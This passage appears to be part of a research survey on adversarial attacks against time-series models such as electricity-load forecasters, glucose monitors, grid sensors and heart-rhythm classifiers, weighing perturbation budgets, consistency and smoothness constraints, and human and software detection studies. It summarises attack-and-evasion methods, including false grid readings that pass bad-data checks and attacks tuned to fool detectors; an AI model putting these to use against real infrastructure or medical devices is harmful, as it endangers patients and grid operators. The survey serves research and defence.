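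Research on diabetes devices often assumes this kind of attacker. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) studies a system in which a wearable monitor sends glucose readings to a phone app, and a neural network uses them to recommend insulin doses. The attacker raises readings to above 125 mg/dL when the patient is fasting, or above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal, so that the network predicts high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low. This could lead to a dangerous overdose. If the true fasting value is 60 mg/dL, the change is at least 65 mg/dL, which is more than four times the ISO tolerance and more than any relative budget below 100% would permit.

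*ROAST* (2026), which trains detectors for similar attacks, assumes the attacker can alter readings between the sensor and the app. The altered heart rate or glucose value must stay within a physiologically feasible range, and the attacker can also read the patient's other data to keep heart rate consistent with blood pressure. Continuous glucose monitors typically report values from 40 to 400 mg/dL, so a limit based on feasible values alone could let the attacker change a reading of 60 to almost any value in that range.

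An attacker can also interfere with the quantity being measured instead of the data feed. In April 2026, France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint about suspected tampering with its weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on the Paris temperature had risen to more than double its usual volume on Polymarket, a site for betting on future events. Investigators had not established the cause when Michigan Public (2026) covered the case, but people on online forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

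If they were right, the thermometer may have stayed within its tolerance throughout, because the air around it really was hot. The reading would then pass the honest-instrument test and still be far from the true temperature in Paris. The spike stood out when observers compared it with readings from another sensor in the city.

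## The case that a size limit is not enough

The temperature spike in Paris stood out because it differed from the reading of another sensor in the city. Relative, spread-scaled and physical budgets of the form |δ(t,d)| ≤ b(t,d) limit each value separately, so they cannot require two values to agree, to add up, or to change gradually. Critics of size limits argue that realism depends largely on such requirements, and on what the attacker can see and alter.

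### One reading, 96 different changes

An attack that perturbs each input window separately can give the same reading different values in different windows, because each window is used to forecast different hours. Raising a noon load of 920 MW, for example, may make one forecast worse and another better.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only three windows contain the reading, and that raising it by 1 MW changes their errors by 0.02, −0.01 and −0.005. With a limit of 92 MW, the attacker has these options:

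| Method | Change in each window | Total added error |
|---|---|---|
| Attack each window separately | +92, −92, −92 MW | 3.22 |
| Add the gradients and make one change | +92 MW in all three | 0.46 |
| Pick one window's change at random and use it in all three | +92 MW (one chance in three) or −92 MW | −0.15 on average |

Attacking each window separately does seven times as much damage as the best single change, but it requires the noon load to be 1,012 MW and 828 MW at once. Using the value from a randomly chosen window reduces the total error on average, because lowering the reading reduces the error in one window by more than it increases the error in the other two combined.

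Su and colleagues define a perturbation as one change to each variable at each time step, and cut the series into windows only after altering it. In each iteration, their attack computes the gradient for every altered window. It then sums each reading's gradients across all the windows that contain that reading, and moves the reading in the direction of the total, with momentum. This takes one gradient computation per window per iteration, the same as an ordinary iterative attack.

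The method of combining windows can change how much damage an attack does. By a rough calculation, if the gradients from 96 windows are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, separate attacks do 96 times as much damage as a random pick, and adding the gradients does about 10 times (√96) as much. If the gradients all point in the same direction, the three methods do equal damage.

Su and colleagues compared their attack with eight others. To make those attacks consistent across windows, they picked one window's change at random for each reading. The table compares their attack with MI-FGSM, the momentum attack it builds on, under the same 10% limit. The white-box figures are rises in the average squared error of the four networks. The transfer figures are averages over all pairs of different networks.

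| Dataset | MI-FGSM, white-box | Summed gradients, white-box | MI-FGSM, transfer | Summed gradients, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The Electricity average depends heavily on one network. Summing the gradients raised iTransformer's error by 55.6% and the other three networks' errors by 15% to 24%. Under MI-FGSM, all four networks had looked about equally robust, with errors rising by 8% to 9%.

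Random picking puts the rival attacks at a severe disadvantage. Five of the eight even lowered SegRNN's error on Traffic. A fairer comparison would use the majority direction across windows for each rival. The summed-gradient attack came close to its peak after one iteration, so most of its advantage probably comes from combining the windows well.

Requiring consistency greatly reduces the damage. Without this requirement, the strongest attack on TimesNet raised the error on Traffic by 105%. The summed-gradient attack, which meets the requirement, raised it by 15.5%. Both attacks stayed within 10% of every value, so the same size limit allowed damage that differed by a factor of almost seven.

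The 105% figure is also specific to TimesNet. When Su and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the other three networks, the error fell by about 1% on average, so an attacker who could not see the model would have gained nothing from them.

Whether an attacker must give a reading the same value in every window depends on where they alter the data. An attacker who edits a database has to give each reading one value, but one who intercepts requests to an outside forecasting service, each containing a full window, could alter the same reading differently in every request. The service could detect this by comparing each request with the previous one, but only if it keeps them.

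### The attack needs next week's data

Consistency does not make the attack possible in real time. To compute the change to a reading with the summed-gradient attack, the attacker needs every window that contains that reading. The last of these windows starts at the reading and covers the next 95 steps, and the attacker also needs the true values for the 96 steps after that. With hourly data, the attacker must know values up to 191 hours after the reading, or almost eight days.

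An attacker who rewrites an archive that someone will later use to test a model can use later readings to decide how to change earlier ones. A live attacker has to falsify the noon reading at noon, before any later readings exist. Su and colleagues justify consistency by saying that nobody can change an observed value retroactively, but their attack chooses each change using information that arrives only after the value is fixed.

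The live attacker cannot simply replace the missing future values with the model's own forecasts. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the difference between forecast and target, so if the target is the clean forecast, the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction.

An attacker can instead push the forecast up or down without knowing the true value. If the forecast is 900 MW and the true load will be 950 MW, pushing the forecast up by 30 MW reduces the error from 50 MW to 20 MW, so the attacker has to guess the right direction. ADJM, the attack behind the 105% figure, trains a classifier to make this guess. Under consistency, it raised TimesNet's error on Traffic by only 1.2%, although random picking may explain much of the drop.

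### Misleading one forecast through other series

An attacker may also want to leave the target series alone, since its owner is likely to watch it closely. Liu and colleagues give the example of a trader who distorts the forecast for one share by moving the prices of others. Their attack cannot change the target series' history and can alter at most κ of the other series.

No single set of per-value limits can express a rule that lets the attacker alter any five of nine series. There are 126 ways to choose the five, and each needs its own set of limits, with a limit of zero on the other four series. Allowing changes to all nine would be too permissive, and fixing the five in advance would be too strict.

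The simpler version of the attack computes changes to all nine series, then keeps the κ series with the largest total changes and restores the rest. A second version learns a probability of altering each series and uses these probabilities to choose the series at random. Its limit applies only on average, so a single draw can alter more than κ series.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on a model that forecasts ten series together from 96 hours of data. On Electricity, the target was one customer's consumption in the last hour of a 24-hour forecast. On Traffic, the target was the last two hours for two road sensors, so only eight other series were open to attack. The table shows the weighted quantile loss, which compares the model's whole range of predicted outcomes with what happened, and a lower loss is better.

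| Limit on series altered (κ) | Electricity, fixed choice | Electricity, random choice | Traffic, fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 |

On Electricity, altering one other customer's history raised the loss by 20%, and altering five doubled it. The random version of the attack more than tripled the loss when it altered five histories. The 20% rise is weak evidence by itself, because the loss varied widely around each average, by about 0.17 without the attack and 0.21 with it.

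On Traffic, altering one or three sensors slightly improved the forecasts. This could be due to how the attack selects series. It designs the changes to work together and then discards most of them, and the series with the largest changes are not necessarily the most harmful.

The attack depends on relations the model has learned between the series. When Liu and colleagues altered one series using a model that takes only that series as input, the loss rose from 0.288 to 0.322. An attack on the same series using the ten-series model raised the loss to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

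These results show that leaving the target untouched does not protect its forecast, but not that small changes are enough. Each altered value could move by half of the largest past reading, which allows changes of several hundred per cent for a customer who uses much less electricity than the largest one. Someone who watches only the target would not see the attack, but the owners of the altered series could easily notice it.

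### Meters that have to add up

Physical laws can rule out combinations of readings even when each reading is plausible on its own. In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) study attacks on power grids and water treatment plants, where such laws link many of the sensors. In their simplest example, an electric current splits into two branches, with a meter on each of the three wires. The reading before the split must always equal the sum of the two readings after it.

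Suppose the meters read 100 amperes flowing in and 60 and 40 amperes in the two branches. A 10% relative budget lets the attacker raise the first reading to 110 and lower the others to 54 and 36. All three changes are within the limit, but the branch readings now add up to 20 amperes less than the inflow reading. Raising all three by 10% would keep the sum correct, because multiplying every reading by the same factor preserves any such relation. A gradient attack would produce this pattern only if it happened to do the most damage.

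For linear relations like this one, the requirement has a compact form. Let Φ be a matrix that contains the coefficients of the equations. The clean readings satisfy the equations already, so the altered readings satisfy them exactly when

Φδ = 0.

For the three meters, this means δ₁ − δ₂ − δ₃ = 0. Sums and multiples of valid perturbations are also valid, so an attacker can build one in small steps. Other systems have inequalities instead. For example, if a water pipe has two metered branches, the flow into the pipe must be at least the sum of the two metered flows.

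To find a valid step, Li and colleagues treat some readings as free, move them along their gradients, and calculate the rest from the equations. This ignores how the calculated readings affect the error, so a step can reduce the error instead of increasing it. In their example, the attacker tries to increase 2x² + 2y² while keeping 2x + y = 2, starting from x = 0.4 and y = 1.2. A small step increases the total if y is the free variable but decreases it if x is. Including the calculated variable's effect in the gradient would fix this.

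The method still worked in a simulated grid with 46 current measurements. The attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 of them and tried to inject false readings that a neural network trained to detect such data would miss. The network had been 98.3% accurate, but it caught none of the false readings when the attacker could see the model and all the measurements. An attack that ignored the equations also evaded the network every time.

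The equations reduced how much false data the attacker could inject by 12% to 41%, depending on the number of meters. This attacker wants large changes, because a small falsification would do little harm to the grid. A size limit meant to make the attack realistic would therefore misrepresent the attacker's aim.

Physical consistency can make size irrelevant to a safety check. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from many redundant measurements and discard readings that do not fit the estimate. Since 2009, researchers have known that false readings pass this check if they satisfy the right linear equations. The check measures only how far readings disagree with the estimate, so doubling a consistent falsification makes it no easier to catch. Operators would need other information, such as the usual range of the load, to reject it.

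Exact equations are also too strict for real sensors, which are noisy. Li and colleagues point out that practical systems tolerate small mismatches, so an attacker needs only an approximate version of the equations. Many relations in forecasting data are even looser. Cold weather usually raises the load, but no equation fixes by how much, so a statistical measure such as the Mahalanobis distance suits these relations better.

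### Limits on the shape of a change

A size limit can also reject changes that leave a series looking almost the same. Suppose the hourly load over five hours is 800, 800, 920, 800 and 800 MW, and an attacker delays the peak by one hour, giving 800, 800, 800, 920 and 800 MW. The third reading falls by 13% and the fourth rises by 15%, so a 10% budget rules out the change even though the peak keeps its height and width.

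Dynamic time warping is a distance that allows for such delays. It matches the points of two series in order, and lets one point match several neighbours in the other series. The cost is the sum of the differences between matched points, and the distance is the lowest cost of any valid matching. A computer finds it by filling in a table:

D(i,j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1) and D(i−1,j−1).

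D(i,j) is the smallest distance obtainable by matching the first i points of x with the first j points of y. In the example, the two peaks match each other and every 800 matches another 800, so the distance is zero.

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa use this distance to define attacks on time-series classifiers in *Dynamic Time Warping Based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2023). Warping can always match each point with its counterpart at the same time, so the warping distance is never larger than the sum of the differences between those pairs. A limit on the warping distance therefore allows every perturbation that the same limit on that sum allows, plus others such as the delayed peak.

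This suits classification better than forecasting. A hand gesture is still the same gesture if the person starts it slightly later. But the timing of an evening peak in electricity demand matters, and an operator could notice that the load had shifted relative to the temperature and the clock.

Belkhouja and Doppa have also proposed limits on statistical features, such as the mean and standard deviation, instead of on individual values. These rule out some changes that a size limit allows. For example, adding 0.8 °C to every reading changes each one only slightly, but it moves the mean by the full 0.8 °C. However, reversing the order of the readings in a window preserves the mean, the standard deviation and every other feature that ignores order, so the limits also need to cover features that depend on order, such as the typical change from one hour to the next.

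Smoothness constraints address order directly. According to Feng and colleagues, Pialla and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to BIM, the basic iterative attack. One simple penalty adds up the squared differences between consecutive changes:

penalty = Σ (δ(t) − δ(t−1))².

The attacker then maximises the forecast error minus a multiple of this penalty. The following perturbations all stay within 0.8 °C over 96 hours:

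| Perturbation | Largest change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alternately +0.8 and −0.8 °C | 0.8 °C | 243 |
| A daily wave between −0.8 and +0.8 °C | 0.8 °C | About 2 |
| A constant +0.8 °C | 0.8 °C | 0 |

An L-infinity limit does not distinguish between smooth and abrupt perturbations of the same maximum size. A penalty on abrupt changes favours perturbations that resemble slow drift or poor calibration. A fixed limit on how fast the perturbation may grow has a similar effect, and Quick and colleagues used one in their wind-farm simulation.

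Requiring smooth perturbations fits poorly with a relative budget, because the limit on each change is proportional to the magnitude of the value being changed. If the power exchange goes from −30 MW to 0 and then to 30 MW, a 10% budget allows changes of up to 3 MW at the first and last points and no change at the middle one. A constant offset, the smoothest perturbation, would therefore have to be zero. Smoothness is also a doubtful standard for data that are not smooth. One household's consumption jumps whenever someone switches on an oven, so a few more jumps might look normal.

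### What a live attacker can know and do

*INTARG* comes closer to a real-time attack. It keeps only a short, rolling record of readings and attacks fewer than 10% of time steps. At each step, it calculates an interval that should contain the next value and attacks when that interval is wider than about 90% of recent intervals.

The attack occurs when the model's intervals are wide, and therefore when the model is least certain, although the paper describes these as moments of high confidence. A wide interval normally indicates low confidence, and the paper explains elsewhere that intervals widen when the data are volatile.

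The paper's main result is that forecast error is up to 2.42 times as large when the attack chooses its moments as when it does not. The choice of volatile periods complicates this result. Such periods are harder to forecast anyway, so the error there was probably high before the attack. The comparison covers only the attacked steps and doesn't give their error without an attack.

The effect of raising the limit supports this explanation. On household data, tripling the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the one-step attack's error by 17% at the chosen moments, compared with 103% for the unselective attack. If the perturbations had caused most of the error at the chosen moments, tripling their size should have raised it more.

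Other parts of the setting remain unrealistic. The attacker has full access to the model's gradients, and *INTARG* does not specify what the attacker uses in place of the next true value when computing them. The attack also leaves the input unaltered at steps it does not select. If this restores readings it altered earlier, the same reading is false in the input to one forecast and true in the input to the next, which violates temporal consistency.

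Limited access to the model can matter as much as limited time. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that white-box attacks on time-series classifiers are unrealistic because attackers can usually see only the model's predictions. When the researchers trained a substitute model on a gesture dataset and transferred attacks from it, only 2.3% succeeded. Estimating gradients from repeated queries worked every time against a convolutional network, but only 18% of the time against a recurrent one.

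Ding and colleagues also limit how many positions the attack changes. To find the positions that matter most, they alter whole stretches of the series, see which stretches affect the prediction, and then search within them. This needs far fewer queries than testing every position. Changing fewer positions also allows each change to be larger under a Euclidean limit. They estimate that changing one position in 50 lets each change be 50 times as large, but the correct factor is √50, or about seven.

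The attacker's view of the inputs can be limited too. In the setting that Li and colleagues consider most practical, the attacker sees only the compromised sensors and must finish before the next sample arrives. Their method samples plausible values for the hidden sensors from historical data and looks for one set of changes that works for most of those values. A white-box attack with a 10% limit assumes that the attacker sees every sensor and has no such deadline.

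### Why would an attacker keep changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues question the size limit itself. They found that more than 50 papers on defending image classifiers and similar models use the same basic rules, in which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may make only a change of small norm. They looked for a real system in which an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. A subtle change might help an attacker, but if it failed, the attacker could try a larger one.

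Their best-known example is about self-driving cars. Researchers often justify studying small perturbations by describing an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a car misreads it. The attacker could instead cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. In load forecasting, the equivalent would be to disconnect the weather feed or send a plainly false temperature.

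Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Every model with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to it. A defence that protects against small perturbations but makes the model less accurate on clean data therefore makes the model more vulnerable to this attack. Much of the apparent success of an attack such as *INTARG*, which is timed for moments when forecasting is hard, may likewise come from errors the model would have made anyway.

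They also show that resistance to small changes may not extend to other changes. The best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defended model failed every time. Another attack drew random lines across the images and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

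Part of this criticism applies less to forecasting. Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers can often choose their starting point, as spammers do when they write a message from scratch. Someone who falsifies today's load readings has to start from today's load, because other sensors and the operator's knowledge limit what is believable, but still has no reason to stop at exactly 10%.

### The budget as a measuring device

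Defenders of norm limits can reply that a budget is meant to measure how badly a model can fail when its input is wrong by a given amount, not to predict what attackers will do. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the standard one-step attack, is also an author of the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. According to that paper, he and his co-authors originally intended small-norm attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. In a footnote, Goodfellow defends such work as basic research that may later help with security.

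In image recognition, small changes make evaluation easy because they leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Forecasting does not need a small limit to keep the correct answer the same, because falsifying yesterday's load record does not affect tomorrow's load, however large the change. The exception is an attacker who changes the quantity itself, as a trader does by moving a share price.

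A limit is still useful because any model will fail if an attacker can replace its whole input with nonsense. Fixing the size of the changes lets researchers compare how sensitive different models are.

The budget also gives a guarantee under certain conditions. Let B be the set of all perturbations within the limits, and S the set that also satisfies some further requirement, such as consistency, smoothness or a physical law. Every perturbation in S is also in B, so

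largest error over S ≤ largest error over B.

If a model is safe against every perturbation in B, it is also safe against every more realistic attack within the same limits, so the analyst does not need to know which requirements the attacker faces. This is the strongest argument for keeping a simple budget, because those requirements vary so much between attackers.

The guarantee depends on the largest error that any perturbation in B can cause, and attacks such as PGD find perturbations that cause large errors but may miss the worst one. A proof that no perturbation in B can push the error above a certain bound would provide the guarantee.

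The guarantee also does not cover attacks outside the limits, such as when someone who controls the weather feed reports −5 °C instead of 2 °C.

Even a correct bound on an attack's damage may be too pessimistic to guide spending on defenses. An operator who prepared for a 105% rise in TimesNet's error would be preparing for an attack that gives the same reading many different values. Among attacks that give each reading a single value, the strongest that Su and colleagues found raised the error about a seventh as much, though a stronger one may exist.

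In a section of the critique where he departs from his co-authors, Goodfellow suggests matching the test to the conditions that a model will face. He considers it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. One image classifier's defence lowers its accuracy on clean images, so by this reasoning the defence is worth using only if attacks of the tested kind make up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

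## Do small percentages go unnoticed?

Su and colleagues claim that changes within 10% are imperceptible, and they support this with plots of altered series but do not run a detector. Other researchers have shown altered series to people or tested software designed to detect attacks. Most of these experiments used classifiers with a single input variable, often a heartbeat signal, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts from many variables.

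### How 10% looks on a chart

How visible a change is on a chart depends on its size relative to the vertical axis, which usually covers the range of the data. Suppose that over a month the load in the three-variable example varies between 600 and 1,100 MW, and the temperature between −10 and 15 °C. A 10% change to a load of 920 MW is obvious because it takes up 18% of the chart's height, but a 10% change to a temperature of 2 °C takes up less than 1% and is practically invisible.

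Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) point out that time series often have large values but vary within a narrow range. In *TSFool*, their method for attacking time-series classifiers, they therefore divide the size of a perturbation by the range of the data instead of by the value itself.

Wang and colleagues also altered one pixel of an image and one reading of a heartbeat trace by the same percentage, 37.72%. The change was hard to see in the image but obvious in the trace. This is partly because an image classifier's input is typically 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 values, while the heartbeat has only 96 readings. Altering a single reading also pulls the line towards it from both sides, which makes a spike. They call this a toy case, and it doesn't show whether a change of a few per cent would be visible, because 37.72% is almost four times the 10% limit.

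### Perturbations that jump between two levels

FGSM moves every reading up or down by the full limit, so under an absolute budget its perturbation jumps between two levels, like a square wave. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), by Xintian Han and colleagues, reports that standard attacks on heart recordings left square-wave artefacts that were not physiologically plausible. Han and colleagues averaged over nearby time steps to produce smooth perturbations that still fooled the classifier, and they describe the resulting traces as indistinguishable from the originals.

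A relative budget allows the same kind of jumps. Suppose three consecutive hourly loads are 900, 910 and 920 MW, and the attack raises the first and third by 10% and lowers the second by 10%. The readings become 990, 819 and 1,012 MW. Instead of rising by 10 MW an hour, they fall by 171 MW and then rise by 193 MW.

Baronov and colleagues trained a network to generate perturbations in one step. These perturbations also have only two levels, the positive and negative limits, so with limits of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, each switch between levels is a jump of 0.6 to 0.8. The network was faster than the iterative gradient attack. Depending on the data and the models, it fooled classifiers on 19% to 97% of the test series, while the iterative attack fooled them on 11% to 99%.

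Baronov and colleagues judged visibility by eye, and often saw high-frequency artefacts in the gradient attacks and sometimes in their own. Their perturbations sometimes looked smoother than those of the iterative attack, but in other cases the iterative attack was harder to see. The limit alone evidently did not determine how visible an attack was.

Feng and colleagues try to avoid such artefacts by penalising changes to the input's frequency content, the mix of slow and fast oscillations in the series. They compared their attack with a version without the frequency penalty, under the same limit of 0.25. They report that their altered series had "fewer burrs", but they base this on one plotted sequence.

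The frequency terms did not always weaken the attack. When the aim was only to make the forecast less accurate, the attack raised one forecasting network's squared error by 34% on one set of transformer data, compared with 50% for PGD. On another set, it raised the error by 91%, compared with 68% for PGD.

### Which changes people consider small

Two studies asked people to compare altered series directly. *ECGadv* (2019), which attacks a heart-rhythm classifier, compares small perturbations with smooth ones. One version of the attack looks for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that fools the classifier. Another ignores size and makes the perturbation as smooth as possible by minimising the variance of the differences between its consecutive values.

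The researchers recruited 57 people without medical training through an online marketplace. Each saw an original recording and two altered versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each of 600 such sets, and the majority preferred the smooth version in 81% of them. The purely smooth version also won 60% of its comparisons with a third version, which combined smoothness with a small penalty on size.

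This is good evidence that pattern matters more than size when people compare two altered charts with the original. The attack that minimised size probably made the smaller changes, but people usually thought its results were further from the original. Those results contained runs of small peaks that are almost impossible in a real heartbeat. However, participants had to choose which version was closer, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed either change without being told to look.

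Wang and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether an altered heartbeat fits in with other heartbeats of its kind. An observer who never sees the original can only make this sort of judgement. To measure it, they define a "camouflage coefficient":

C = (distance to the original class / typical distance within that class) ÷ (distance to the wrong class / typical distance within that class).

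Each distance is between the altered series and the average series of a class. A coefficient below 1 means the altered series is still relatively closer to its own class than to the one the classifier mistakes it for. A small change can have a high coefficient if it moves a series away from its own class, so the smallest change is not always the hardest to notice.

Sixty-five volunteers looked at seven pairs of charts, each pair showing a heartbeat altered by TSFool and one altered by PGD. They chose the TSFool version as the better fit to the original class in 87% of their answers. But averaged over ten datasets, TSFool changed readings by 4.6% of the range and PGD by 22.7%, so the volunteers may have been responding to the size of the change, its pattern, or both.

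In another set of seven questions, the volunteers compared TSFool's heartbeats with the original class and the wrong class. They chose the original class in 57% of answers and the wrong one in 36%. For two of the seven heartbeats, most volunteers chose the wrong class, even though the attack was designed to avoid this.

### When experts notice a change but do not suspect an attack

Doctors usually read heart recordings to make a diagnosis, not to look for tampering. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the attack by Han and colleagues made a classifier mistake normal recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 74% of the recordings tested. Two clinicians who read the altered recordings mislabelled only 1.4% of them. This shows that the recordings could still be diagnosed correctly, but not that the alterations were invisible, because a doctor can see an odd wiggle and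 still name the rhythm correctly.

This seems to have happened in the *ECGadv* study. Three cardiologists classified 12 original recordings and 36 altered versions, mixed in random order. They gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original. They saw some of the perturbations but thought instrument noise might have caused them.

Neither size nor pattern affected these diagnoses. The cardiologists did as well on the recordings with implausible small peaks as on the smooth ones. The researchers suggest this is because cardiologists look at the intervals between the main peaks, while most of the perturbations fell in the troughs. What an expert notices therefore depends on the task. For example, a grid operator who watches the daily peak may overlook changes to the load at night.

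For an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, Wessell (2023) showed six medical professionals 206 altered heartbeats and 13 natural ones, and asked whether each was natural or computer-generated. The altered heartbeats came from attacks that minimised different measures of distance from the originals. One of these, the Wasserstein distance, treats each series as a pile of material and measures the work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

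| Distance that the attack minimised | Judged natural |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | 40% |
| L-infinity | 43% |
| Wasserstein | 46% |
| Euclidean and Wasserstein, in four different mixtures | 42% to 45% |
| None (natural heartbeats) | 51% |

Overall, the readers called 57% of the altered heartbeats computer-generated, but they also said this of 49% of the natural ones, so they did barely better than guessing. If all the judgements were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

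The reader study does not show that the attacks were well hidden, because the readers could not recognise natural heartbeats either. One of them explained afterwards that doctors have little experience of reading a single beat. The Euclidean attack made the smallest changes in Wessell's plotted example, but readers took its results for natural least often. However, the differences between the distance measures were not statistically significant.

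### Detectors trained on attacks

Software can check every reading without seeing the original, and even a very simple detector responds to both the size and the pattern of an attack. Suppose the grid operator's software raises an alarm whenever the load changes by more than 130 MW in an hour, which clean data almost never do. If the load is near 900 MW and normally changes by about 10 MW an hour, a 10% attack that alternately raises and lowers the readings creates jumps of about 180 MW and sets off the alarm. A 5% attack with the same pattern creates jumps of about 100 MW and does not. An attack that raises every reading by 10% also avoids the alarm, because it causes only one jump of about 100 MW, when it starts.

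Researchers can also train a neural network, called a discriminator, to tell altered series from clean ones. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) trained discriminators on six public datasets and four types of network. They started with strong attacks of ten steps of 0.03 each, which can change a value by up to 0.3. Whenever a discriminator was more than 90% accurate, they reduced the step size by a fifth and trained the discriminator further.

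After five to eight reductions, the ten steps could change a value by at most 0.05 to 0.1. The discriminators still classified more than 85% of the series correctly, so even these attacks, the weakest of the group, were often detected. Accuracy was almost perfect on the strongest attacks, which shows that size clearly affects detection when the type of attack stays the same.

Half of the series in this test were clean, so an accuracy above 85% means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than 30%. Sokerin and colleagues don't report the two rates separately, though the balance between them matters in practice. If a detector wrongly flagged 15% of clean windows, an operator who checked a new window every hour would get three or four false alarms a day and might soon start to ignore them.

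They then designed an attack to evade the discriminator. At each step, the attacker tries to increase

classification error − α × log D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the series has been altered. Lowering D raises the total, and α sets how much the attacker cares about concealment. The table compares this attack with the ordinary iterative version of FGSM and with an earlier attack that penalises abrupt changes. F1 combines the share of altered series that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

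| Attack | Damage to the classifier (1 minus its F1) | Discriminator's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative attack | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Attack with a smoothness penalty | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Attack that also targets the discriminator | 0.74 | 0.12 |

The attack that targeted the discriminator usually went undetected and still did 86% as much damage as the ordinary attack. The discriminator's score against the ordinary attack is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a test set that was half clean. Results also varied widely. On one dataset, the discriminator completely missed the ordinary attack on a convolutional network.

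The averages don't compare attacks at equal perturbation size, since Sokerin and colleagues chose the best settings for each attack separately. Some of their individual examples better isolate the effect of the perturbation's pattern. They ran the ordinary and concealed attacks at equal strength on the same series, and both changed the classifier's prediction. The discriminator scored the ordinary versions close to 1, meaning they were almost certainly altered, and the concealed versions below 0.2.

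These examples suggest that a perturbation's pattern can determine whether a detector catches an attack of a given strength, but they have two weaknesses. First, the attacks were equally strong only in that they used the same settings. An attack whose steps often reverse direction makes smaller changes, so the concealed perturbations may have been smaller as well as differently patterned. Second, the attacker knew the discriminator, which had trained only on ordinary attacks. It might have caught more of the concealed attacks if it had trained on those too.

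### Detectors that look for anything unusual

An operator who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would need a general anomaly detector. Wang and colleagues tested four of these on ten datasets. The table lists the average change, as a share of the data's range, and how much of the altered data each detector found. C&W is a gradient attack that keeps the Euclidean size of its changes small, and HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's predicted labels.

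| Attack | Average change | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.7% | 49% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| C&W | 5.2% | 13% | 12% | 7% | 34% |
| TSFool | 4.6% | 10% | 8% | 13% | 32% |
| HopSkipJump | 3.9% | 16% | 11% | 23% | 51% |

PGD made by far the largest changes, and all four detectors detected it more often than any other attack. Among the other three attacks, larger changes were not reliably detected more often. HopSkipJump made the smallest changes, but every detector detected it more often than TSFool, and three of the four detected it more often than C&W. The LSTM detector, which uses a recurrent neural network, detected half of HopSkipJump's alterations even though they averaged less than 4% of the range.

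The pattern of the changes is a plausible explanation for the detector results, but so is the choice of targets. TSFool attacks only series that resemble ones the classifier already gets wrong, while the other attacks alter every series in the test set. When Wang and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on the series TSFool had chosen, HopSkipJump's average change rose to 5.2%, slightly more than TSFool's. The detector results therefore don't separate the effects of the size of the changes, their pattern and the choice of targets.

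The detectors also raised many false alarms. Wang and colleagues don't report the share of clean data that each detector flagged, but they report the share of its alarms that were correct. Against TSFool, only about 3% of the isolation forest's alarms were correct, or roughly 28 false alarms for every real one. The best result came from the local outlier factor against PGD, with two to three false alarms for every real one. With so many false alarms, an operator would have little reason to act on any single one.

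Anomaly detectors are themselves vulnerable to small perturbations. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked detectors that monitor satellites, a Mars rover and computer servers, with perturbations of at most 0.1 standard deviations. In the worst cases, the detectors' performance fell to zero. One detector, used at the Korean Aerospace Research Institute, correctly found an anomaly in the original satellite data but flagged the entire input as anomalous after the attack.

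Tariq and colleagues consider attackers who want to hide real anomalies and attackers who want to cause false alarms. Both target the detector. An attack on a forecasting model has a different aim, and may or may not disturb a detector that watches the same data. Still, the satellite example shows that changes of a tenth of a standard deviation can be very noticeable if the attacker wants them to be.

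### Random changes of the same size

Researchers often show that a model is vulnerable by comparing an attack with random noise of the same size. For example, the wind-farm controller coped with random sensor errors but failed against errors chosen by an attacker.

Such a comparison can hold the size of every change fixed and vary only the pattern, which a test of stealth would need. But it usually measures how much the changes damage the model, not whether anyone would notice them. If each reading of an hourly load were changed by 10% in a random direction, the direction would reverse between neighbouring readings about half the time, producing many jumps of about 20% of the load's value. These jumps might hardly affect the forecast, but anyone looking at the chart would see them.

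Han and colleagues added a little random noise to their altered heart recordings and smoothed the result. The new versions could still fool the classifier for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked, so the attack does not depend on one exact pattern. An attacker could produce many versions, which would make it harder to detect the attack by looking for a known perturbation.

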